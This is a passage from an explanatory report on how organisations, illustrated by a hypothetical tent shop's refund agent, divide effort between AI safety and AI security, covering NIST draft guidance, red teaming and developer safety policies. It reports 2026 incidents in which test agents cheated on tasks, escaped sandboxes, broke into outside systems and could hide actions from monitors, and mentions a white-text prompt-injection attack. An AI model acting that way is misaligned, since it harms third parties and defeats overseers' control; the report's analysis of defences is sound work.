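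RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers, told them about these interests and asked them to look for bias in the method. The invited experts, rather than the organisers, gave the scores. But the organisers had found those experts largely through their own professional networks, and people with professional ties to a red-teaming company may well think highly of red-teaming. A similar list from a second panel, chosen by someone with no commercial interest in the results, would be reassuring.

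Even then, the list would cover a narrower question than Fellside's. The experts ranked AI security projects only against each other, not against fixing the agent's trouble with muddled English or adding a second proof of identity to the supervisor's login.

### Who gives the answers

A survey's result can depend on which employee fills it in. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed 536 people in cyber security and IT and found that half of the leaders believed their organisation had a formal programme for governing AI, but practitioners disagreed. Either one group is wrong about a fair number of companies, or the two groups mean different things by "formal programme". For example, a director at Fellside might count a policy document as a formal programme even if the people running the agent have never opened it.

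Unfortunately, many of these surveys ask only security staff. A security chief sees attempted break-ins every week but may never see a complaint about a wrong refund, because another department handles those, so the chief could rank accidents low. Product managers would probably have the opposite bias.

Georgian's *The governance gap* comes closest to listing accidents and attacks together. The investment firm surveyed 252 technical decision-makers at companies that sell software to other businesses. More than half reported an AI-related incident in the past year, most commonly hallucination (false model output presented as fact). Hallucination is an AI safety hazard, but Georgian discusses these results under the heading "security incidents". A reader who saw only the headline figure could think that more than half of the companies had been attacked.

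No known survey has asked safety staff and security staff the same questions about the same risks. Kumar and colleagues interviewed suitable people, a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, but they asked only about failures caused by an attacker and expressly left out accidents.

Fellside's manager could run a very small survey like this herself. She could give the product manager and the head of security the same risk register, ask each of them separately to divide £10,000 among its rows, and then have them explain the largest difference to each other. Two people's answers wouldn't be evidence about other companies, but if the head of security put nothing towards the muddled emails, she would want to know whether he had seen that they cost £18,000.

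## Standards and guidance: what they ask for and in what order

Published guidance might help if the head of security and the product manager can't agree on how to divide the £10,000. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a list of security outcomes for organisations that use AI, with priorities for each. It is also preparing more detailed controls and advice on handling incidents. The list is a good way to choose between security tasks, but it is much less help in ranking the white text against the muddled emails, because NIST wrote it for cyber security and covers accidents only briefly.

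The guidance is voluntary, and following it wouldn't excuse Fellside from the law in the places where it sells tents.

### How NIST's draft sets priorities

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which describes a security programme as 106 outcomes, such as having backups that work. The company decides how to achieve each one. The draft considers how AI affects each outcome and rates the outcome's priority separately for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI.

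Outcomes rated 1 are among the most critical, and a company should typically address them first, followed by those rated 2. A rating of 3 means the outcome is "foundational", or generally important but less urgent. Megas and colleagues warn that a 3 doesn't mean low priority, and they expect companies to adjust the ratings to suit their circumstances.

The ratings may also change before NIST finishes the document. NIST published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reported that a fuller draft would follow later in 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May, but in the autumn its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no newer draft.

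"SI" stands for "super intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US government departments to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", so Fellside's manager may find the same project under two names. In these documents, the new term covers everything the old one did, including an agent that answers emails.

### One outcome and its ratings

Outcome PR.AA-05 deals with access permissions. To achieve it, a company sets out in a policy who and what may use each system, then enforces and reviews that policy. The policy should follow the principles of least privilege and separation of duties. Separation of duties means that no one person or program controls every step of a sensitive task.

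Megas and colleagues advise companies to give AI systems their own permissions, separate from those of other users and programs, and to grant an agent only what its role requires. Their three ratings are:

- **Securing AI systems: 1.** AI systems can interact in complex and unpredictable ways, so the company may need new policies for them.
- **Using AI for defence: 2.** AI can spot unusual logins that older rules would miss. If the company uses agents for defence, it should review their privileges regularly, as it would for any other privileged account.
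- **Thwarting attackers who use AI: 1.** Standard practice applies, but the company needs strong access policies because attackers can use AI to guess or steal credentials on a large scale.

At Fellside, least privilege would mean that the agent can open only the sender's own record and orders. Separation of duties would mean that a second person approves large refunds. Of the shared controls, these two would help the company most, and both come under a single outcome that has a 1 in two of its three ratings. Least privilege also has some experimental support from the tests of CaMeL.

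But the entry doesn't specify how narrow the permissions should be, so the manager still has to choose the limit on refunds herself. An agent that can open one customer's record and refund any amount has fewer privileges than one that can open every record, and Fellside could reasonably say that either has the privileges its role requires. The entry also refers to 12 controls in NIST's general security catalogue but doesn't rank them.

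### Where Fellside should change the order

The table gives the ratings for seven of the outcomes, with an example of what each could mean for Fellside.

| Outcome | Securing AI | Using AI for defence | Thwarting attackers who use AI | A task for Fellside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and record vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 1 | Put the white text in the risk register |
| Keep logs for monitoring | 1 | 1 | 1 | Record every email the agent reads and every refund it attempts |
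| Limit access permissions | 1 | 2 | 1 | Let the agent open only the sender's record |
| Understand the services the company depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 | Tell staff which kinds of email the agent misreads |
| Authenticate users | 3 | 2 | 2 | Ask the supervisor for a second proof of identity |
| Assign responsibility | 3 | 1 | 2 | Name an owner for the agent |
| Learn from security tests | 3 | 3 | 2 | Hire someone to attack the agent, then fix what he finds |

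Fellside doesn't use AI for cyber defence, so it can ignore the middle column of ratings. The first four tasks are sensible places to start. A small company could go wrong on the last three by following the numbers too literally.

The rating for authentication is low partly because NIST assumes that a company already has a cyber security programme. Many of the 3s come with the remark that standard cyber security practices apply, meaning that AI adds nothing special to the task. A 3 may therefore mean that a company should already be doing the task. There are exceptions, such as protecting stored data, which comes with the same remark but gets a 1 for securing AI. Fellside can't assume that its ordinary defences are in place, because a thief has already got into its refund system with a stolen password.

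Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, also appears under another outcome, protecting networks from unauthorised access. That outcome is rated 2 for securing AI and 1 for thwarting attackers who use AI, so the same purchase could count as a 1, a 2 or a 3. The second proof of identity works equally well whether or not the thief used AI to write his phishing email, so Fellside has little reason to care which rating applies.

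Naming an owner is given a priority of only 3 for securing AI, although Megas and colleagues advise making a human responsible for an AI system's actions. Fellside should give it a priority of 1, because nobody yet owns the problem of the agent accepting customers' claims about the warehouse.

Learning from tests also deserves a higher place if Fellside plans to rely on a filter, because filters did badly against the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. A company that buys a filter this year and leaves testing until it has finished all the 1s and 2s could wrongly believe for a long time that it has solved the problem.

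Legal requirements pose a similar difficulty. Understanding legal, regulatory and contractual requirements is rated 3 for both securing AI and thwarting attackers. But Air Canada had to compensate a customer for what its chatbot told them, and Fellside should find out what its agent can commit it to before spending much on anything else.

Combining the ratings doesn't help much either, because the more purposes a company has, the more outcomes become urgent. If the manager takes the more urgent of the two ratings that apply to Fellside, five of the first seven outcomes under risk assessment are rated 1, compared with three for securing AI alone.

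### What the ratings leave out

Megas and colleagues say that the priorities don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, and the draft doesn't give costs. As in Gekker and colleagues' rankings, the most important step may not be the best value. A company could use NIST's ratings to draw up a shortlist, then compare the cost of each task with the losses it should prevent.

The manager would have to supply the figures for those losses herself. Estimating how likely threats are and how much harm they could do has a 1 in all three columns. Megas and colleagues refer readers to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, to help them understand the effects. She can learn from the catalogue that white-text attacks exist, but not how often Fellside will face them.

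The draft also says that companies should calculate and rank AI risks differently from other software risks, because AI systems are generally less predictable. It gives that outcome a 2 in every column. It doesn't include a formula or a worked example, so it wouldn't replace the ranges in Fellside's register.

The draft's largest omission is accidents. Megas and colleagues limit its scope to cyber security, but they list confident wrong answers among the risks of AI, and several of the security outcomes cover such answers. Under these outcomes, companies should explain an AI system's known limitations to its users, have guardrails and backup plans, and train staff to recognise unreliable output. Explaining the limitations and training staff are both rated 1 for securing AI.

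This advice works best when a person reads the model's answer before it leads to any action. A security analyst who has learned to recognise a hallucination can ignore it. But Fellside's agent pays refunds itself. The customer who got a refund on her stove has had no training, and even a well-trained employee may not learn of the mistake until the money has gone.

The advice on using AI for defence offers Fellside a more useful idea. Megas and colleagues suggest human checks and confidence thresholds, which show whether an AI output is reliable enough to act on. Fellside could let the agent pay when the email names one product and the order matches, and send everything else to a person. It should base the threshold on facts like these, which ordinary code can check, because a model may report high confidence even when it has misinterpreted an email.

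The draft also gives an example that applies to the customer database. One search tool looks up records with exact database queries, while another uses AI to find records with a similar meaning. The company can tightly control what the first tool returns, but the second is harder to control. Megas and colleagues advise treating a model as just as sensitive as the data it learned from and the data it can reach. By that standard, an agent that can open every customer's record needs as much protection as the whole database, which is another reason to narrow its access.

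### Control overlays

An outcome doesn't specify how to achieve it, so a company may want more exact instructions. NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to AI through "overlays", which select controls for one kind of system and adjust them to fit. An overlay for agents might specify which of the 12 access controls matter most and what each would involve.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five proposed overlays, which cover generative AI such as a language-model assistant, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for AI developers. Fellside needs the single-agent overlay for now. The overlay for groups of agents would matter if Fellside gave the warehouse its own agent.

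NIST originally hoped to issue a first public draft of its guidance early in the US government's 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025. By October 2026, its project page listed only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) had released for discussion that January. Predictive AI includes models that forecast a shop's tent sales. Some of the advice may carry over to agents, but agents can also take actions that a forecasting model can't, such as sending money to a stranger.

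Fellside shouldn't delay its own work for the overlay. David C's advice to restrict the agent's tools with ordinary code is already specific enough for a programmer to start on. If the overlay comes out next year with a longer list, the company can compare that list with David C's advice.

The overlays will focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, which suit attacks such as the white text much better than accidents such as the stove refund.

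The overlay for developers may cover misuse. NIST thinks developers would benefit from a mapping between its security catalogue and its draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. The customer who got Fellside's agent to write a fake delivery notice was misusing a model that Fellside rents from a supplier. If NIST completes the mapping, Fellside could ask the supplier which controls are in place. Fellside would still need its own rule about what the agent may write to people outside the company.

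### Where prompt injection and a wrong answer land

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers a broader range of risks than the draft profile, including bias and fairness, as American Banker notes. But it refers readers elsewhere for security, so a company that wants NIST's advice on AI safety, AI security and information security needs at least two documents. NIST is also revising the framework.

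MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plan to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to cyber incidents. NIST is considering a Part A on cyber security incidents that involve AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The plan followed a workshop with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society.

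Fellside's white text and its mistaken stove refund would end up in different places in each document:

| Document | White text in an email | Refund on the wrong product | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Security, with a pointer to the Cybersecurity Framework | Safety, or another of the qualities of a trustworthy system | The organisation, which should also document effects on outsiders |
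| Draft Cyber AI Profile | A vulnerability to record and defend against | A limitation to explain to users | Security staff for the white text; whoever trains and informs users for the refund |
| Planned incident guidance | Part A | Part B, if NIST writes it | The people who respond to the incident, with suppliers where necessary |

The second row shows the clearest difference in who does the work. Megas and colleagues expect cyber security practitioners to protect AI systems from hostile inputs. For wrong answers, they mostly want the organisation to tell people about the system's limits. Nobody in that row has the job of making the agent better at reading muddled English. At Fellside that job belongs to the product manager, who might never read cybersecurity guidance.

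The incident plan has the opposite problem, because NIST's proposed division puts misuse in Part B with malfunctions, even though the customer who wrote the fake delivery notice acted deliberately. The division is defensible, but if a company gave Part A to its security team and Part B to its product team, the fraud would go to people who have never investigated fraud.

It may also take time to find out which part applies. Suppose Fellside has refunded a tent that never reached the warehouse. An employee who has to choose between Part A and Part B before doing anything will waste the first hour, because only an investigation can show which one applies.

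The first steps are much the same in both cases. For AI incidents, Megas and colleagues recommend reducing the system's access to data, tools or networks, finding the problem in the logs, and restoring a stable earlier version of the model. Fellside could combine these into one short procedure: stop the agent from paying, save the email and the log, look for similar refunds, and only then decide who should investigate. Restoring an earlier model would help if retraining had caused the fault, but not if the cause was white text that the earlier model would also have obeyed.

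According to MeriTalk, workshop participants worried that automated attacks and agents' failures could happen faster than people can respond. Fellside can reduce that danger with a limit in its payment software, such as suspending refunds after 20 in an hour. The limit would work whether the refunds came from a fraudster or a bug. Participants also wanted a clear division of responsibilities between companies and their suppliers. Fellside should find out in advance whom to call at the developer it rents the model from, and what records that developer keeps.

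### How far to trust the priorities

Megas and colleagues call their ratings "a subjective exercise", based on observations in the field, expert judgement or both. They drew on published literature and public working sessions. This process can catch obvious mistakes and gather experience that no single company has, but it doesn't show that companies that follow the ratings lose less money.

The support for the ratings also varies. Many entries cite laws, standards or research papers that informed them. Others, especially those on attackers who use AI, have a note that AI-specific references are still to come. All three ratings for allocating adequate resources to security have that note. Megas and colleagues have asked readers how AI-specific considerations should affect the priorities, so the method is still under discussion.

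Some of the advice addresses gaps that other research has found, such as the weak protection of agents' identities reported in Zeltser and Yu's survey. For securing AI, the draft gives a 1 to managing identities and credentials, and it advises companies to give each AI system a unique, traceable identity. If Fellside's agent used the supervisor's account, the log couldn't show which of them had paid a refund. That is a good reason to give the agent its own account, though it doesn't show how much money this would save.

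A large company could measure some of this itself. Suppose the American chain has 50 shops, each with as many misread emails as Fellside, and it tightens permissions in 25 of them, chosen at random. Over six months, the other 25 would make about 5,000 mistaken refunds. If tighter permissions prevented even 10% of the mistakes, the shops that had them would make about 500 fewer, a far bigger difference than chance would normally produce.

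The same trial would show very little about prompt injection. The ten shops' pooled records gave an estimate of one successful fraud per shop every three years. At that rate, the 25 unprotected shops would suffer about four frauds in six months. If the permissions halved that number, the chain would be comparing four frauds with two, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To measure the effect on attacks, the chain would have to run the trial for years, pool its results with other companies, or pay testers to attack both versions of the agent.

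## Case reports: how AI developers reassigned effort

Microsoft has a team that attacks its AI products and also looks for failures that occur without an attacker. Its report is one of the few that describe how a named organisation divides this work. OpenAI and Anthropic published fuller accounts in 2026, after agents they were testing got into other organisations' computers.

### One team for both jobs at Microsoft

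Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, mainly to find ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products by October 2024. The team concentrated on application security in 2021, but has since spent more time on what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as violent or biased content.

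The team describes every test under the same headings, which include the system, the weakness, the impact and the "actor" the testers imitate. The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. In one test, the team found that a video-processing product used an outdated component through which an attacker might have reached internal systems. The fix was to update and isolate the component. In other tests, the team played distressed users, such as someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot would reply. The same headings therefore cover both a conventional cyber risk, such as the outdated component, and a poor reply to a distressed user, which would be an AI safety hazard.

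Although the team grew out of security work, Bullwinkel and colleagues complain that most AI safety research assumes an attacker. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to extract it.

To decide what to test, the team starts from the harm a product could do and works back to the ways it could happen. It skips attacks that the model is too simple to understand. It also favours simple attacks, because real attackers rarely use ones that need a lot of resources. Fellside could use the same method. Its agent can pay refunds and write to strangers, so a tester should begin with those two abilities.

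Microsoft's red team only finds problems. The product teams have the resources to fix them, and other teams run the standard safety benchmarks. Fellside could hire one specialist to play both a fraudster and a confused customer in tests, but it would also have to set aside a programmer's time to fix what the specialist finds.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many flaws the team found, how many the product teams fixed or what the work cost. They also can't show that two separate teams would have done worse. They use "safety" mainly to refer to harmful content, so they might give little attention to a refund on the wrong stove.

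### Capability thresholds

Fellside's register ranks risks by likely loss, but some AI developers use capability thresholds instead. The developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, and decides in advance which safeguards a model with that ability must have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares three developers' policies of this kind. All three policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards aren't good enough.

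To apply a threshold, the developer only has to find out what the model can do. It doesn't have to estimate how often anyone will attack, which is the figure Fellside has most trouble with. Measuring the model's capabilities can also be hard, so it matters what happens when the tests are inconclusive.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that one of its models had a dangerous capability, so it brought in the policy's stronger safeguards without waiting for proof. It combined better protection of the model's weights with limits on misuse, including filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Each safeguard would be much weaker without the other, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filters. One threshold therefore led Anthropic to spend on both conventional cyber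 risk and AI security threats without having to rank them.

A good safeguard can still leave gaps if the company doesn't apply it to everyone who uses the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover Anthropic's contractors until April 2026. By then, the company had had the filters for eleven months.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (making models behave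 as intended) and public policy, and many of them need work from several departments. A single list of goals suits a shared budget, but it is a weaker commitment than a pledge to pause, because a company can miss a goal and carry on, and outsiders can fairly easily check whether it has kept a pledge to pause.

OpenAI still uses a threshold for hacking ability. Under its *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level, and began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

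The Critical rating requires safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model acting without permission. That is sensible, because the same skill makes both dangers worse. Fellside could write a small version of the rule, requiring any agent that can pay out money to have its own account, a refund limit and a complete log before it goes into service.

### The agent incidents of summer 2026

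In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test and placed the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got round the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human attacker directed them. OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents were largely looking for ways to cheat on the test.

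Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Under the two-question sorting, this incident was an AI safety hazard, but to Hugging Face it was a break-in. The isolation failed because of flaws in ordinary software, a conventional weakness. OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security in its technical report, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

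OpenAI had several chances to stop the incident. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the run continued. On 4 July the agents took down an internal service by overloading it. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within days the agents had found another way out.

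The people who led the July repair didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. They handled the compromised server as a security team should, but the models still tended to look for ways round their limits. This is the clearest real example of what an organisation can lose when it treats a problem as belonging to only one field. Someone else had noticed the odd behaviour, but apparently nobody connected it with the server repair in time.

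OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The second result probably overstates how effective the monitoring is, because OpenAI had by then improved it using lessons from this incident. Still, the company had useful safeguards on its public products that it hadn't applied to its own tests.

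Anthropic began to review its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible. A week later it reported three incidents in which its models had entered real computer systems. An outside testing partner had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. In one case, a model gained administrator access to another organisation's system and reached someone's personal data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

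The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic, objecting that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes attacks by the company's models on real systems to failures in both security and alignment. The models' internet connection should have been closed, but the models also seem to have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had made this worse by telling them they had no internet access. A separate incident suggests that closing the connection wouldn't have been enough. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given one of Anthropic's models internet access for a test, and the model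 took unauthorised actions during that test too.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to restart. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

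OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. A single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. Monitoring covers all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

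The 30-minute rule is worth copying because it lets the teams act without first agreeing whose problem it is. However, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If Fellside paid £2,000 a month to run its agent, monitoring at that rate would add £400. The hourly limit on refunds would probably be enough for a shop.

The early results look good but come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July test and added tempting targets outside their scope. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued those targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. OpenAI had changed Astra's training in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

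In September the new isolation failed in a different way when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

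During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its sandboxes. They found unknown software flaws and more configuration errors, which OpenAI fixed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

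In September OpenAI also proposed safety cases that would cover training, containment and monitoring. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written them in industries where accidents kill people. A safety case for the July tests would have had to justify running hacking agents without the usual monitors, and writing that justification might have led someone to object.

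A safety case written in June might also have given false comfort. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, so the safety case could have cited those tests as evidence. An outside reviewer would help only if they had the time and access to attack the sandbox themselves.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had moved people to security well before July. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its new model, Mythos, was valuable enough to attract skilled thieves, and its staff were using far more agents than the old monitoring could handle. The company redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from training new models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

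Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their usual work, and most teams had met them by early summer. The results included fewer accounts with permanent access to model weights, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic unless someone allows it. Both are standard information security measures that should also limit a misbehaving agent, which makes them shared controls.

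Anthropic worked on the models' behaviour at the same time. It had found that some training tasks rewarded cheating or were impossible to complete honestly. In April it paused changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for repair. It later trained a model on 80 of the flawed tasks to test their effect. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and none of the production models it tested behaved as badly. This is stronger evidence than most of the case reports offer, because Anthropic also tested the version of the model from before this training.

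But the July incidents came from tests run by outside partners, which the spring effort had not covered. The security team had concentrated on thieves and on agents inside the company. After July, Anthropic suspended outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also suspended the riskier kinds of training for several weeks, added a filter that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and asked partners to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed.

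At the end of the year, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

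### Where the effort came from

Neither company published a budget for these changes, so it isn't clear how much new money each spent. Most of the effort they describe came from product work and new model development.

| Change | Company | What gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Security drive from April | Anthropic | Most new product features; some research on new models |
| Repair of training tasks in April | Anthropic | About a month of changes to training |
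| Training pause after July | OpenAI | Two weeks of training on models intended for release; a longer delay to the largest run |
| Wider monitoring | OpenAI | Computing power equal to about 20% of the activity monitored |
| Pause in hacking tests after July | Anthropic | Safety and security testing |
| Second training pause in September | OpenAI | 11 days of training on the most capable models |
| Later start for the next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks; staff from training and from running models |

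An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety checks also delayed Astra's release to customers by some weeks.

Safety and security work did hinder each other slightly. While Anthropic's hacking tests were suspended, the company learned less about what its unreleased models could do. OpenAI's stricter rules also delayed alignment research that needed the same computers. OpenAI responded by moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so ordinary research waited longest.

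This suggests that Fellside's manager, who has been dividing £10,000 among three kinds of risk, could also take time from feature work. She could ask the product manager to delay the agent's next feature by two weeks, so that a programmer could build the warehouse check instead of teaching the agent to arrange exchanges. Anthropic's strict criteria would be useful here too, because without them the programmer might return to the exchanges with the check half finished.

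### How far to trust these accounts

Almost all of these details come from the companies themselves, and both had reasons to look responsible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

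Selling shares can also encourage frankness, because a company has to warn investors about what could go wrong. Anthropic's filing acknowledges that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The delays are somewhat more convincing as a sign of its priorities because they had a cost. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic, is less impressed. He writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

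OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, the outside reviewers of the July incident, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June, which matter most for understanding how the company divided responsibility.

There is no comparison group either. Both companies changed their training, isolation and monitoring within a few months, so nobody can say what changing only one would have done. An autumn with few incidents could mean that the controls worked, or that the companies had paused the riskiest tests.

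AI developers are also very unlike Fellside. They build models that can hack and test them with the safeguards off, and they have hundreds of engineers they can reassign. Fellside rents a model with the supplier's safeguards on, and its agent is far more likely to refund the wrong stove than to attack another company.

Ordinary organisations rarely publish accounts like these. The nearest examples are brief statements from two American public bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents had searched in unexpected ways. The Department of Education said it had found no evidence that its website or databases were affected, and the Securities and Exchange Commission said the agents had not accessed any private information. Neither statement describes a change in priorities, but they are a reminder that an organisation can be exposed to someone else's AI accident. If a stray agent tried to get into Fellside's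 refund system, the best protection would be the same patched servers and second proof of identity that Fellside needs against thieves.

Fellside can also avoid the developers' most basic mistake, which was taking less care with tests than with products. If it pays a specialist to attack the agent, it should provide a copy connected to invented customers and a payment system that can't send real money. Before the attack starts, someone should try to issue a refund from the copy and check that no money leaves the bank.
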